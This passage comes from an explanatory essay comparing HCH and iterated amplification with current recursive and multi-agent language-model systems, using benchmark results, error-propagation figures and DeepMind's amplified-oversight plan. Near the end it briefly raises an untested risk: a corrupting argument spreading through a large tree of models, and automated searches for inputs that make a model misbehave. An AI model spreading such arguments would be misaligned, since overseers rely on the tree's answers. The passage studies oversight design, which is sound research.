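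The pairs task is the best evidence here that deeper trees can help, which Ought never managed to test. But it has only 20 questions, and the third level added little or nothing on the other tasks. Results were also mixed for Qwen3-Coder, a more error-prone open model. Going from no calls to three levels raised its score on the documents task from 46.0 to 68.7 but lowered its score on code questions from 66 to 44. On average it did worse at greater depths. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent syntax errors, which extra levels spread to the calls below.

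Another test suggests that much of the difficulty lies in choosing how to divide a problem. On a set of long problems made of interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could call other models, and 65.6% when it also had hints about how to divide the problems. In mathematics, the freedom to divide problems lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, but adding hints raised it to 32.0%. This fits the view that HCH would depend heavily on Hugh's instructions. However, the best results relied on people who already knew how to divide the problems.

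Training can teach some of this skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate 1,000 successful runs by a larger one. The smaller model's scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%, although the examples came from different tasks. They trained only the root's part, reasoning that a good sub-call is much like a good answer to an ordinary question.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a design even closer to HCH. Each call sees only its own part of the problem, may make further calls, and returns only an answer. Nodes in weak HCH follow almost the same rules, but each node is a person.

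### A research team made of models

Companies also sell systems of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one in which a lead model plans a search and gives parts of it to "subagents", which search the web at the same time and report back. A lead Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on the company's own research test. The multi-agent system found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by splitting up the list, while the single model searched for them one after another and failed.

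The comparison did not control for the amount of computation. Anthropic reports that a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the multi-agent system's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, and Anthropic says that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem.

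Some early failures resembled those in Ought's trials. The lead model started 50 subagents for simple questions. When it gave only a short instruction to research a semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic improved the results mostly by rewriting the prompts. It instructed the lead model to give each subagent a clear objective and boundaries, and to use one agent for a simple fact but more than ten for complex research.

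Anthropic found the system a poor fit for most programming, where the parts depend on each other and subagents would need to share what they know. The lead model also had to wait for a whole group of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked. This describes the system in June 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but people in an HCH tree would face the same restriction by design.

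### Comparisons at equal cost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams, giving both the same tools, prompts and amount of computation. It tested five arrangements in 260 combinations of models and tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. Relative to a single agent, dividing the work improved performance by as much as 80.8% and reduced it by as much as 70.0%.

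| Kind of task | Arrangement | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | A coordinator directs the others | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Agents talk to each other directly | +9.2% |
| Planning a sequence of steps in a game | Any team | −39% to −70% |

Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can do separately, but in planning each step limits the later ones, so agents can't work on a later step without knowing the earlier ones. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. With a fixed budget, coordinating leaves less effort for the task, and a strong agent has less to gain from it.

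The arrangement affected how mistakes spread. When agents worked independently and a program merely collected their results, errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2. A coordinator who checked the results reduced the factor to 4.4. HCH resembles the second arrangement because every node reads the replies from below. But the calculation in which two out of three four-level trees contained a mistake assumed a much more careful worker than any of these models, and a factor of 4.4 at each of ten levels would be ruinous. (Kim and colleagues measured it for whole systems, not for each level.)

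*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require combining facts from several places, using three families of models. It found that, with the same number of tokens for thinking, a single agent did as well as the teams or better, unless something had seriously damaged its ability to use the material it was given.

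Information theory offers a reason, as *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) explains. Suppose one agent reads a text X and sends a summary S to another, who has to find the answer A. The data processing inequality states that

I(A; S) ≤ I(A; X),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text did, so an ideal reader would always prefer the text. Real models are not ideal readers, and they often overlook things in long texts. There is also a proof on the other side of the dispute, which finds that the relative advantage of a team grows as a task gets longer, without any limit.

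*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* tries to predict how long a task must be before a chain of agents doing five steps each beats one agent doing everything. The prediction is calculated from two measurements of agents reconciling a ledger. The first is how a single agent's performance changed as the task went on. The second is the loss from a handoff, measured by comparing agents that continued their own work with agents that passed it to a new agent. Ought's relay programmers lost a great deal of time to handoffs, and some spent their whole ten minutes reading notes.

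The same work considers teams of copies that each attempt the whole task and compare results. If a single attempt fails with probability ε, and a share ρ of this risk is common to all copies, adding copies can't reduce the failure rate below ρε. With ε = 20% and ρ = 0.3, the limit is 6%. Enough copies would beat a single agent whose error rate levels off at 10% however long it thinks, but not one whose error rate falls to 4%. This problem is unusually severe for HCH because all its nodes are copies of one person.

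*When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that subagents help when the parts of a task have few links between them, but a single agent is often better when everything is connected. Performance peaked at a modest number of agents, and extra levels of delegation did not consistently improve it.

These comparisons are less damaging to HCH than they may seem. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that dividing a question does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of M together do only 10% better than one, M can still learn from the result, and after distillation it no longer needs the other nine. The relevant comparison is between M and an Amp(M) that uses much more computation, and Anthropic's experience suggests that extra computation often helps. The losses on planning are more serious. If dividing a task makes the answer worse no matter how much computation is used, M has nothing to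 learn from Amp(M). A single agent given the same amount of computation might also be a better teacher, although it would not keep a person involved in every step.

### How current systems differ from HCH

All these systems share HCH's basic plan, but they lack most of the features behind Hubinger's case for its safety.

| | HCH | Current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills a node | A chosen person, or a faithful imitation of one | A general language model that imitates nobody in particular |
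| How the nodes learned | By imitating that person's answers | From text by many people, and often from rewards or human preferences afterwards |
| Relation between nodes | Copies of the same person | Often different models, with a stronger one at the root |
| Depth | Unlimited in the ideal version | Usually one to three levels |
| What happens to the answers | A model learns to give them directly | The user receives them, and the model usually stays the same |

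The second row matters most for safety. Roe and colleagues note that nearly all developers now train their models on some form of preference, and many add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. Zhang and colleagues trained one of their recursive models this way. A tree of such models is more like the alternating tree of approval-based amplification than like a tree of people, so even if it answers questions well, that isn't evidence that HCH would be well-meaning. Because the trees have been shallow, nobody has tested how far a corrupting argument could spread through a large one.

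No developer appears to have said publicly that it trains a model towards HCH, though companies reveal little about their training, so this doesn't rule out private attempts. Google DeepMind's published approach, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, relies on "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people work out why a model gave an answer and whether the answer is good. The model then learns from people's judgments. The plan also includes active learning and automated searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, both of which Hubinger wanted to combine with imitation. But people in DeepMind's plan judge the model's answers rather than write answers for it to copy, so the plan uses approval, not imitation, in the choice between the two that Hubinger described in 2020.
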